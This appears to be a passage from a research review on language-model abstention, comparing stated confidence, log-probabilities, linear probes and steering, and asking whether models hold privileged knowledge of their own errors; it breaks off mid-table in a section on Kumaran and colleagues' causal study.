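Stated confidence predicts fairly well which answers a model would withhold if given the choice, provided that the rating format suits the model. On SimpleQA, Qwen's numerical ratings predicted its abstentions with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with only 0.65 for its labels. For Gemma 4, labels did better, at 0.80 compared with 0.60 for numerical ratings. The two formats don't agree closely. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, was between 0.36 and 0.51 on SimpleQA and only 0.03 for Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro.

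Stated confidence is also a poor guide to how many answers a model would withhold, because that depends on the model's cutoff for answering. Removing one warning from the prompt halved GPT-4o's abstention rate. A rating can show which answers a model would withhold first even if the model never withholds enough of them. This helps to reconcile Kumaran's result with RiskEval, in which Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose.

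Stated confidence may predict only whether a model gives or withholds an answer, not other behaviour that seems to require confidence. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often placed bets that contradicted their confidence, failed to use a search tool when their confidence was low, and defended low-confidence answers while abandoning high-confidence ones when a user challenged them. If stated confidence measured a general readiness to stand by an answer, the models should have defended their high-confidence answers instead.

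Stated confidence is a much poorer guide to when a model should abstain than to when it does. With the standard prompt, Gemma 4 withheld 17% of its wrong SimpleQA answers and 14% of its right ones, so its abstentions barely separated wrong answers from right ones. Its label ratings still predicted those abstentions with an AUROC of 0.80. A researcher who checked the ratings only against Gemma's abstentions would think they worked well, even though those abstentions had little to do with whether its answers were correct.

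GPT-4o was somewhat better at choosing which answers to withhold, but it withheld 65% of its right answers along with 85% of its wrong ones. Log-probability confidence was the better basis for a cutoff set outside the model in all four non-reasoning models, with AUROCs for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80.

A model can base its decision to abstain on a good signal and still set the cutoff in the wrong place. In the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues told a model to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model gave only 12% of its answers. Almost all of these were correct, and its selection was close to the best possible for that number of answers. But 91% of the answers it withheld were also correct, so under the 60% rule it should have given most of them.

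## Linear probes and the gap between what they decode and what the model does

A linear probe can show that a model's activations contain information that its output doesn't reflect. Several studies use probes to argue that a model "knows" a question has no answer but answers it anyway. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers built the probe, and above all on what they trained it to predict.

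### Building a probe

Researchers first choose a layer and a token position, often the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question but hasn't begun its reply. They run the model on many questions and, for each one, save the activations at that point as a list of numbers, h, usually thousands long. They also label each question, such as 1 for unanswerable and 0 for answerable.

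The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for questions labelled 1 and low for questions labelled 0. Once w and b are fixed, p depends only on how far a question's activations lie along the direction of w.

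In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method that skips this training. To get w, they took a model's average activations on questions it got right and subtracted its average activations on questions it got wrong. A w calculated from 2,560 questions worked as well as one calculated from more than 48,000.

A probe has thousands of weights and can fit its training questions by chance, so researchers test it on other questions. Choosing the best of many layers and positions by test score would still exaggerate the probe's accuracy. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) avoids this by using a separate fifth of the training questions to choose the layer and position, and using the test questions only once.

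### What the label measures

Answerability is a property of the question, so answerability labels are the same for every model and don't measure a particular model's knowledge. Correctness labels depend on the model's answers, so researchers have to run the model and grade what it produces. Refusal labels record only whether the model declined to answer, not whether it should have.

The direction researchers find also depends on which examples they compare. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan calculated one direction for refusing harmful requests and another for declining questions the model couldn't answer. In Llama 3.1 8B they were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.049. But *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which used closely matched prompts, found that the two kinds of refusal share a dominant direction and differ mainly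 in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found partly shared directions. Harmful requests and obscure questions differ in topic and wording, so unless the prompts are matched, the "refusal" directions include those differences too.

### Unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B

*Abstention Geometry: Knowledge and Behaviour Are Dissociable*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports one of the clearest gaps between a probe and a model's behaviour. It used SelfAware, a set of 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions. Many of the unanswerable ones are subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B distinguished the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of the accuracy on each group, so chance is 50%). The model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

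Llama also declined 641 answerable questions, about 27% of them. It was therefore slightly more likely to decline a question that had an answer than one that didn't. If declining counts as calling a question unanswerable, Llama's own balanced accuracy was about 48%. Some of the 641 refusals may have been sensible, because the answerable questions came from sets such as TriviaQA and a model of this size would get some of them wrong.

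A second probe, trained to predict when Llama would correctly decline, reached at most 74.1%. The post interprets this to mean that Llama only weakly represents its choice to abstain. Alternatively, Llama may not yet have computed that choice by the end of the prompt. In Gemma 4, Kumaran's probe for the later decision was also much less accurate before the answer than after it.

Along the answerability direction, the unanswerable questions that Llama answered were farther on average from the answerable questions than those it declined. Answerable questions averaged about +1.5, declined unanswerable questions −1.47, and answered unanswerable questions −1.82. This suggests that Llama was not mainly answering borderline cases. The post suggests that the most extreme questions may be silly ones that prompt a playful reply. They may also include philosophical questions, which a model can reasonably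 discuss without declining. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, classified which replies were abstentions, and the post reports a manual check of only 15.

The probe's 97.4% is also hard to interpret. All the answerable questions came from existing question sets, while SelfAware's creators assembled the unanswerable ones separately. A probe that only distinguished trivia questions from other questions would therefore score very well. The post acknowledges that its direction might represent a related property such as plausibility.

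The post reports no steering experiments and names steering as the natural next step. Its results therefore show that Llama's activations differ between the two sets of questions, but not that this difference affects whether Llama answers.

### Missed medical hazards

The post cites a similar gap in *Interpretability without actionability*, by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), who did try steering. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 144 described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. This raises the same question of why a model doesn't act on information in its activations, although the task is not abstention.

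Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. They subtract the share of hazards Qwen detected from the probe's AUROC, although the two measure different things. A fairer comparison would set the probe's cutoff to give as many false alarms as Qwen did, and then count the hazards the probe caught. Some of the gap came from the program that searched Qwen's replies for urgent advice. A refined version of the program raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%.

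The probe could also have identified hazards partly by detecting who wrote each case. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of those were hazards. A classifier that called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right on 320 of the 400 cases and have an AUROC of about 0.83. Training and testing a probe on only the physician-written cases would remove this clue.

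Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed hazards by changing Qwen's activations while it wrote its reply. They added its average activations for hazards it had detected minus the average for those it had missed. At moderate strength, this corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards but made Qwen miss 5 it had detected. Adding a random direction did about the same. At the highest strength, adding the difference corrected 19 and made Qwen miss 4 others, so three-quarters of the missed hazards remained. They also used a second network to find 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen's activations. Setting the top 20 to the levels they had when Qwen detected a hazard produced no change.

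### Knowing and saying

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained one probe to predict whether a mathematics problem is unsolvable and another to predict whether the model treats it as unsolvable. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. In one variant, the task is to count the licence plates whose two letters are both different and the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. The first probe predicted from Llama's activations that the problem was unsolvable, and the second predicted that Llama would treat it as solvable.

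The paper calls what the two probes detect "knowledge" and "verbalization". The table gives each probe's AUROC and the cosine similarity between their directions. The last two columns cover only unsolvable problems and show how often only one probe's prediction changed when the prompt said the problem was very likely unsolvable.

| Model | AUROC, unsolvable | AUROC, says so | Cosine | Only "unsolvable" changed | Only "says so" changed |
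|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 9% | 30% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 10% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 8% | 55% |

The directions are distinct but overlap, especially in the larger Qwen model. The model's stated verdict was easier to predict, which is unsurprising because Xiros and colleagues took activations from throughout the response, including parts where the verdict may already have appeared. In a reasoning version of Llama, the AUROC for the stated verdict started below that for solvability and overtook it as the response went on.

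The hint made all the models decline more unsolvable problems, while they still declined few solvable ones. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the hint mainly changes a model's response, not its internal information about whether a problem is solvable. But this difference comes partly from how they trained the probes. They combined activations from several prompts. A problem has the same solvability label under every prompt, so training favors a solvability probe that ignores the prompt. The label for the model's response changes with the prompt, so the response probe learns to use information about the prompt. One prompt, which named the likely defect, appeared only with unsolvable problems, so the solvability probe could also have learned to recognize that prompt.

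Steering the models gave mixed results. Strong steering made Qwen3-4B decline roughly 60% to 80% of a sample of solvable problems, up from about 1%. Xiros and colleagues then steered only at tokens where the solvability probe gave the problem a more than 50% chance of being unsolvable. This kept abstention low on solvable problems and still raised it on unsolvable ones. However, the improvement depends on a probe trained on the correct labels, as in Miao and Ungar's correction of stated confidence.

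In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same steering changed the probes' predictions but had no detectable effect on abstention at any strength. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the directions exist in these models but don't drive abstention.

### Predicting wrong answers

For a threshold rule, the most relevant label is whether the model's answer will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues calculated a correctness direction from TriviaQA for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested it on five other question sets. They used activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The table compares the AUROC of this direction and of stated confidence for predicting correct answers in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

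| Questions | Range across six models | Llama 3.3 70B, direction | Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

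The direction worked well on other factual questions and, surprisingly, on simple arithmetic. It was close to useless on GSM8K, possibly because success on a word problem depends on steps the model hasn't yet carried out when it finishes reading the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also calculated a direction from each of the other sets. Some of these transferred poorly and were mostly orthogonal to one another, which suggests they captured clues specific to the questions they came from.

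Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions lay further towards the "wrong" end of the direction than questions the models tried and got wrong, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also reflects confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they calculated the direction, so some of this separation may come from the labels.

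Transfer also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that, on other question sets, a correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs.

Probes may be most useful when a model is confidently wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found that misleading information in the prompt often made models confidently wrong. They used the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities to pick out important tokens, then trained a probe on the activations at those tokens. The probe detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores alone.

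### Clues the probe can exploit

Training a linear probe finds the pattern in a model's activations that best predicts labels supplied from outside the model, whether or not that pattern affects later layers. A model has to represent a question's topic and style to reply to it, so if unanswerable questions have a distinctive style, a probe can predict the labels even if the model doesn't represent answerability.

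In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, for example, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B was 98.2% accurate at identifying questions about events after the model's training data ended. A classifier that saw only the question text reached 95.2%, largely because the questions mentioned the year.

A different problem is that a probe can learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were studying whether an early language model represented parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

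| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe did almost as well with random labels, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the language model. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear probe memorized a lot. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random labels is an unnatural task, for which the best possible probe just memorizes words.

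Control tasks need adjusting for questions because each question normally appears only once. A probe therefore can't predict random labels on new questions, so a good result on this control would prove little. A better control preserves the misleading clue the probe might be using. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes on activations from different positions in a model's reasoning. Because position alone partly predicts the label, one control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

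The equivalent control for answerability would shuffle labels among questions from the same source. This would not work with SelfAware if each source supplied only answerable or only unanswerable questions, because shuffling would leave every label the same.

Testing a probe on a new dataset is a more direct check, because the old dataset's peculiarities are unlikely to help it there. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used four datasets of questions about text passages, including questions the passages don't answer. An ordinary linear probe detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions from the dataset it was trained on, but its detection rate fell by an average of 30% on the others. The rate fell by only 7% for a direction chosen for its effect on the model's behaviour.

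Researchers can also remove obvious clues from the questions themselves. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, wrote matched pairs of mathematics and programming questions in which one version is possible and the other breaks a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may answer 0. Across 11 models, a single direction separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.939. Length and difficulty didn't explain this. The AUROC was still 0.80 on a separate set of word problems matched for length, and the same method separated hard questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61.

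Even so, Du and Hu examined the behaviour of four models in detail and found that none outright refused any of the 50 impossible questions sampled for each model and subject, though the models sometimes pointed out the problem in other ways. This is better evidence of a gap than the SelfAware result, because differences in style can't easily explain it.

### When steering changes refusals

The main reply to these doubts is that steering along a probe's direction sometimes changes the model's behavior. If the direction only reflected the question's style, adding it to the activations shouldn't make the model decline to answer.

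Lavi and colleagues report one of the largest effects. They calculated many candidate directions and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable", the word they had told the model to use when declining. Adding this direction raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 97%. Subtracting it lowered abstention to 19%, which suggests that the model normally relies on something along this direction when it declines.

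But adding the direction also raised abstention on answerable questions to 95%. Lavi and colleagues chose the direction because adding it made the model produce the word "unanswerable", so it may act mainly on that output and not on the model's assessment of the question. The direction also classifies questions well, which shows that the output and the assessment are related, as they should be in a model that often declines correctly.

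Du and Hu steered models with a direction calculated from the questions alone and compared it with random directions. Adding this direction made Mistral 7B treat possible questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model treat impossible questions as valid. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more common than with a random direction. The method failed for mathematics in Qwen3-14B. Where it worked, the models mostly said the question was invalid, and explicit refusals such as "I don't know" hardly increased.

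A direction can also control how a refusal begins without controlling whether the model refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* describes steering Qwen3-1.7B with a probe trained to distinguish the model's refusals from its wrong answers. Most of the model's refusals begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". With strong steering, 97% of replies to questions it had previously got wrong began with wording typical of a refusal, but only 30% were refusals. In the rest, Qwen went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without steering, produced about as many refusals.

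Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all correct answers intact, so Qwen hadn't been refusing questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. Steering along the correctness direction had no comparable effect.

A direction's accuracy at classifying questions is a poor guide to how strongly it affects behaviour. In the same study, a probe refitted on a slightly different version of the activations separated refusals from wrong answers as well as the original probe did, but had half the effect when used for steering. Aaliyan reports a more extreme case, in which a probe for declining unknown questions was 100% accurate on new examples, but removing its direction only weakly affected abstention.

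A steering experiment can fail even if the model uses the information a probe decodes. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or the model may encode the same information in other directions. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for their change at a single layer. Successful steering may push activations well outside their normal range, so it shows that a direction can affect the model's behavior, but not how much it normally does.

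## Whether probes read a model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting something about that model, such as a failed attempt to recall a fact. It may also be detecting that the question is hard for other models too. One way to tell these apart is to run a different model on the same questions and train a second probe on its activations to predict the first model's errors. If the second probe does equally well, the first may be using only information that both models have.

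Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. They trained each model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, and compared the predictions on TriviaQA questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 41% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. A pure measure of difficulty would have ranked the two groups of questions the same way for both models, so P(IK) contained some information specific to each model, but the averages differed by only five to seven points.

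They also trained each model to predict which questions the other answered correctly. Model B predicted A's correct answers as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. B was slightly better than A at predicting B's correct answers (0.872 versus 0.846).

### What the question alone gives away

The simplest predictor external to the model takes only the question as input. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) built one from a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, far too small to store most of the answers. A classifier trained on the encoder's output predicted, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets, whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly.

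Some of the clues are easy to identify. Llama does better on some subjects than others, and it can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Faulty answer keys also help the classifier. If a key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, other correct answers count as errors, and the classifier can learn to expect such errors on questions of that type.

On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, a small neural network trained on Llama's activations reached an AUROC of 0.89, and the question-only classifier reached 0.83. When tested on subjects that were not in the training data, they scored 0.70 and 0.58, so much of the original performance depended on recognizing the subject. But the difference between the two scores grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so Llama's activations contained something that the question-only classifier missed.

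Seo and colleagues treat this difference as the model's self-awareness, but it is only a rough estimate, because AUROC scores aren't additive and a tiny encoder may miss signs of difficulty that any large model would detect. Llama's own output probabilities transferred to new subjects better than the probe did. When the prompt told Llama to answer in one word, the probabilities' AUROC was 0.69 on the original questions and 0.73 on the new subjects. A few probabilities carry little information about a question's subject, which leaves less room for this shortcut.

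According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier given features of the prompt, and most probing studies leave out this comparison. Kumaran and colleagues made the comparison when studying how Gemma detects its own errors. A classifier using the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted whether Gemma would accept its answer with an AUROC of only 0.56, so simple features of the wording don't explain their probe's success.

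*LLMs Encode Their Failures* separates what people find hard from what a model finds hard, using about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes predicted the human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the models' own success rates with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. The lowest correlation was for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, but a probe trained on that model's successes still predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. The probe must therefore have detected more than what students find hard, although it could have detected what language models in general find hard rather than what this model does.

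### Using one model to predict another

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning whole language models to predict correctness, instead of training linear probes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B each to predict its own correctness on MMLU questions and the other model's. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and another also saw the answer. The table shows the AUROC for each combination.

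| Model predicted | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the models could see Llama's answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting which were right. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject. When they couldn't see the answers, the two models did about equally well, and the researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

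Their main evidence is prediction accuracy, which is a weak test here. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so predicting "correct" every time would have done as well. AUROC is more informative. In the three pairs of models with question-only scores, self-prediction averaged 0.005 to 0.013 higher than prediction of the other model. This may reflect a small advantage, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

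Fine-tuning might also destroy a model's knowledge of itself, so Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models predict one another without training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, but it predicted itself less well than it predicted any of the others.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single copy of Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, including its own, and called it a Generalized Correctness Model. For comparison, they trained a separate predictor for each of the eight models, with the same total amount of data. The general predictor was more accurate for all eight, averaging 82.9% against 80.7%. When predicting Qwen3-8B itself, it had an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. On Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. The researchers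 conclude that the general predictor suffers "no penalty for predicting models apart from itself".

The general predictor saw the answers, and much of its skill came from judging whether they were true. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Predicting errors well therefore doesn't require privileged knowledge, but this doesn't show that models have none. With errors limited to 5% of the answers given, the general predictor also allowed 30% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own log-probability confidence.

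### The agreement confound

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide privileged knowledge, which they define as information about a model's correctness that its own internal states contain but outside observers can't recover. To measure it, they train a self-probe to predict the model's correctness from its own activations, and external probes to predict the same model's correctness from other models' activations. They call the self-probe's lead over the best external probe the premium gap.

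They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K). They also trained external probes on an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for tasks such as search and doesn't answer questions. Every probe used activations from the question's last token, at every fifth layer.

On the full test sets, the self-probes had no advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, they did slightly better than probes on the embedding model, but only Gemma's self-probe clearly beat the probes on other models. Gemma's activations were also usually the best external source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so its self-probe may have done better only because those activations represent questions better.

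The problem with this comparison is that the models tend to get the same questions right. On average, two models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Suppose that two models, A and B, each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 500 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 300 |

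Suppose a probe on B's activations perfectly detects whether B will be right and contains no other information. When used to predict whether A will be right, it is correct on 800 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on the 200 where only one model is right. Its AUROC is 0.79, which would be respectable for a self-probe on A, even though the probe detects only B's knowledge.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the two models disagreed. Training only on those questions would have let an external probe learn to reverse the other model's signal. The table shows the premium gap in AUROC, averaged over layers, from a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen3-32B.

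| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Where the models disagreed, the self-probes had a small advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics. The advantage was statistically significant for all three original models on all three factual datasets, but it was less consistent on Mintaka when Qwen3-32B was included.

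Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the self-probe covers about 5% of the distance between the best external probe and a perfect AUROC. That is only two or three hundredths of AUROC. The figures for TriviaQA and HotpotQA imply that the self-probes' own AUROC on the disagreements was only about 0.49 to 0.57. At the best layer, the advantage was larger, at 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC for the three original models.

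### Whether testing on disagreements favours self-probes

An external probe that predicts Llama's success from Gemma's activations learns mostly from questions that both models get right or both get wrong. On these questions, Gemma's success predicts Llama's, so if Gemma's activations contain private information about its own success, the probe will learn to rely on it. That information is always misleading on questions where only one model is right. A probe on Llama's own activations doesn't have this problem, so it could beat the external probe because Gemma has privileged knowledge about itself, even if Llama has none.

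Ashuach and colleagues reply to a related objection, but their reply doesn't remove the bias. The objection is that models tend to disagree on borderline questions, which alone might help self-probes. They argue that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes declined more. But the external probes would also decline more if their information had been reversed.

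The mathematics results show that selecting questions on which two models disagree doesn't by itself create a gap between self-probes and external probes. The mathematics questions were selected in the same way, and the models disagreed on them slightly more often, but the self-probes had no advantage. On GSM1K the external probes generally did better, although that set has only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of models. The gap on factual questions requires at least one model in each pair to have private information. Since it appeared in every pairing of the three original models, at least two of them must have some. The gap may reflect the private information of both models in a pair, so its size probably overstates how much either one has.

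### Recalling something and being right

The factual self-probes may detect whether the model recalls anything about the subject. Ashuach and colleagues found that these probes had almost no advantage in early layers. The advantage appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network and grew from there, which fits the model retrieving facts gradually. In mathematics, self-probes had no consistent advantage at any layer.

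They also reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, gave the list to the model, and trained a new probe on the resulting activations. On the factual sets, the new probe kept 54% to 75% of the original probe's advantage over chance, so much of the signal comes from which people, places and things a question mentions rather than from what it asks about them.

Familiarity with a subject is a poor guide to correctness when a model confidently recalls the wrong thing. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may give Chicago as his birthplace. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated such errors from guesses about unfamiliar subjects. They blocked information about the subject from reaching the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject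 if the output changed more than the average for correct answers. For Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors were of this kind.

The table shows how well three signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers in Llama, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Errors associated with the subject | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
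| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probe detected ordinary guesses very well, but page views alone did nearly as well without any access to the model. The probe was much worse at detecting false associations. The same was true for Mistral 7B, where its AUROC was 0.92 for guesses and 0.63 for false associations. This gap is partly due to how the researchers sorted the errors, because they counted an error as a false association if the model relied on the subject, as it does when it answers correctly. The probe still did better than chance on these errors, so the activations contain some information about them.

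The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to abstain. After they trained it to decline questions it had answered with ordinary guesses, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind and about 30% of those it had previously answered correctly. When they instead trained it to decline questions it had answered from false associations, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

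A probe can also detect a model's own judgement of an answer, which is specific to the model but differs from correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where the two conflicted. Directions calculated from correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. In all four models, a direction for the model's own judgement transferred both ways between mathematics and factual recall, while a direction for correctness did not. If the same applies to the self-probes of Ashuach and colleagues, the probes' small advantage may partly reflect which answers a model would endorse.

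### Two answers to the same question

Another way to rule out difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer that one model gave to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs each token through the same layers four times. The main task was logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin trained linear probes on activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, using only attempts that had not stated an answer by that point.

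On the first 599 puzzles, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens written so far. This comparison does not account for difficulty, so the gap is not strong evidence of hidden information. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, including the length of the proof it required and which option was correct. The baseline then reached 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, an improvement of 0.053 over the baseline (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109), so the activations added little, and possibly nothing, to what the difficulty of the puzzle already predicted.

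The comparison within puzzles gave a clearer result. Among 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (confidence interval 64% to 83%). The baseline did so 52% of the time.

However, the probe may have detected how soon the model reached its answer. In most pairs, the model reached the wrong answer sooner than the right one. When Kirin examined all 237 pairs from the second set, the probe picked the right answer 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner, but only 52% of the time otherwise. The result also did not clearly extend to other problems or to another model. The probe picked the right answer 53% of the time on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and 57% of the time for a related model on the logic puzzles, and both confidence intervals included chance.

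The information was also available outside the model's activations. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, about as often as the probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary text generation, where a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on activations. Ruling out difficulty therefore doesn't show that a probe reads privileged knowledge, because the same signs may be visible in the model's text.

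Kirin's early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold once the baseline included a simple check of agreement between attempts. The model had answered each puzzle four times, and the check counted how many of the other three answers agreed with a given one. The baseline also used the answer's length, its token probabilities and the facts about the puzzle.

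## Whether models use internal confidence when they abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their internal confidence to decide whether to answer. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, then used that to predict which questions it would decline when allowed to. Next they tried to change one model's internal confidence. Finally, they told the models how confident they needed to be before answering.

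### Predicting which questions a model declines

Four models first answered 1,000 four-option SimpleQA questions with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded log-probability confidence in each chosen answer and asked for stated confidence in a separate request. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. They measured confidence before adding this option because it would take probability away from the answers.

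The table gives the results. The last column is the log-probability confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstention rate | Accuracy of answers given | Even chance of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
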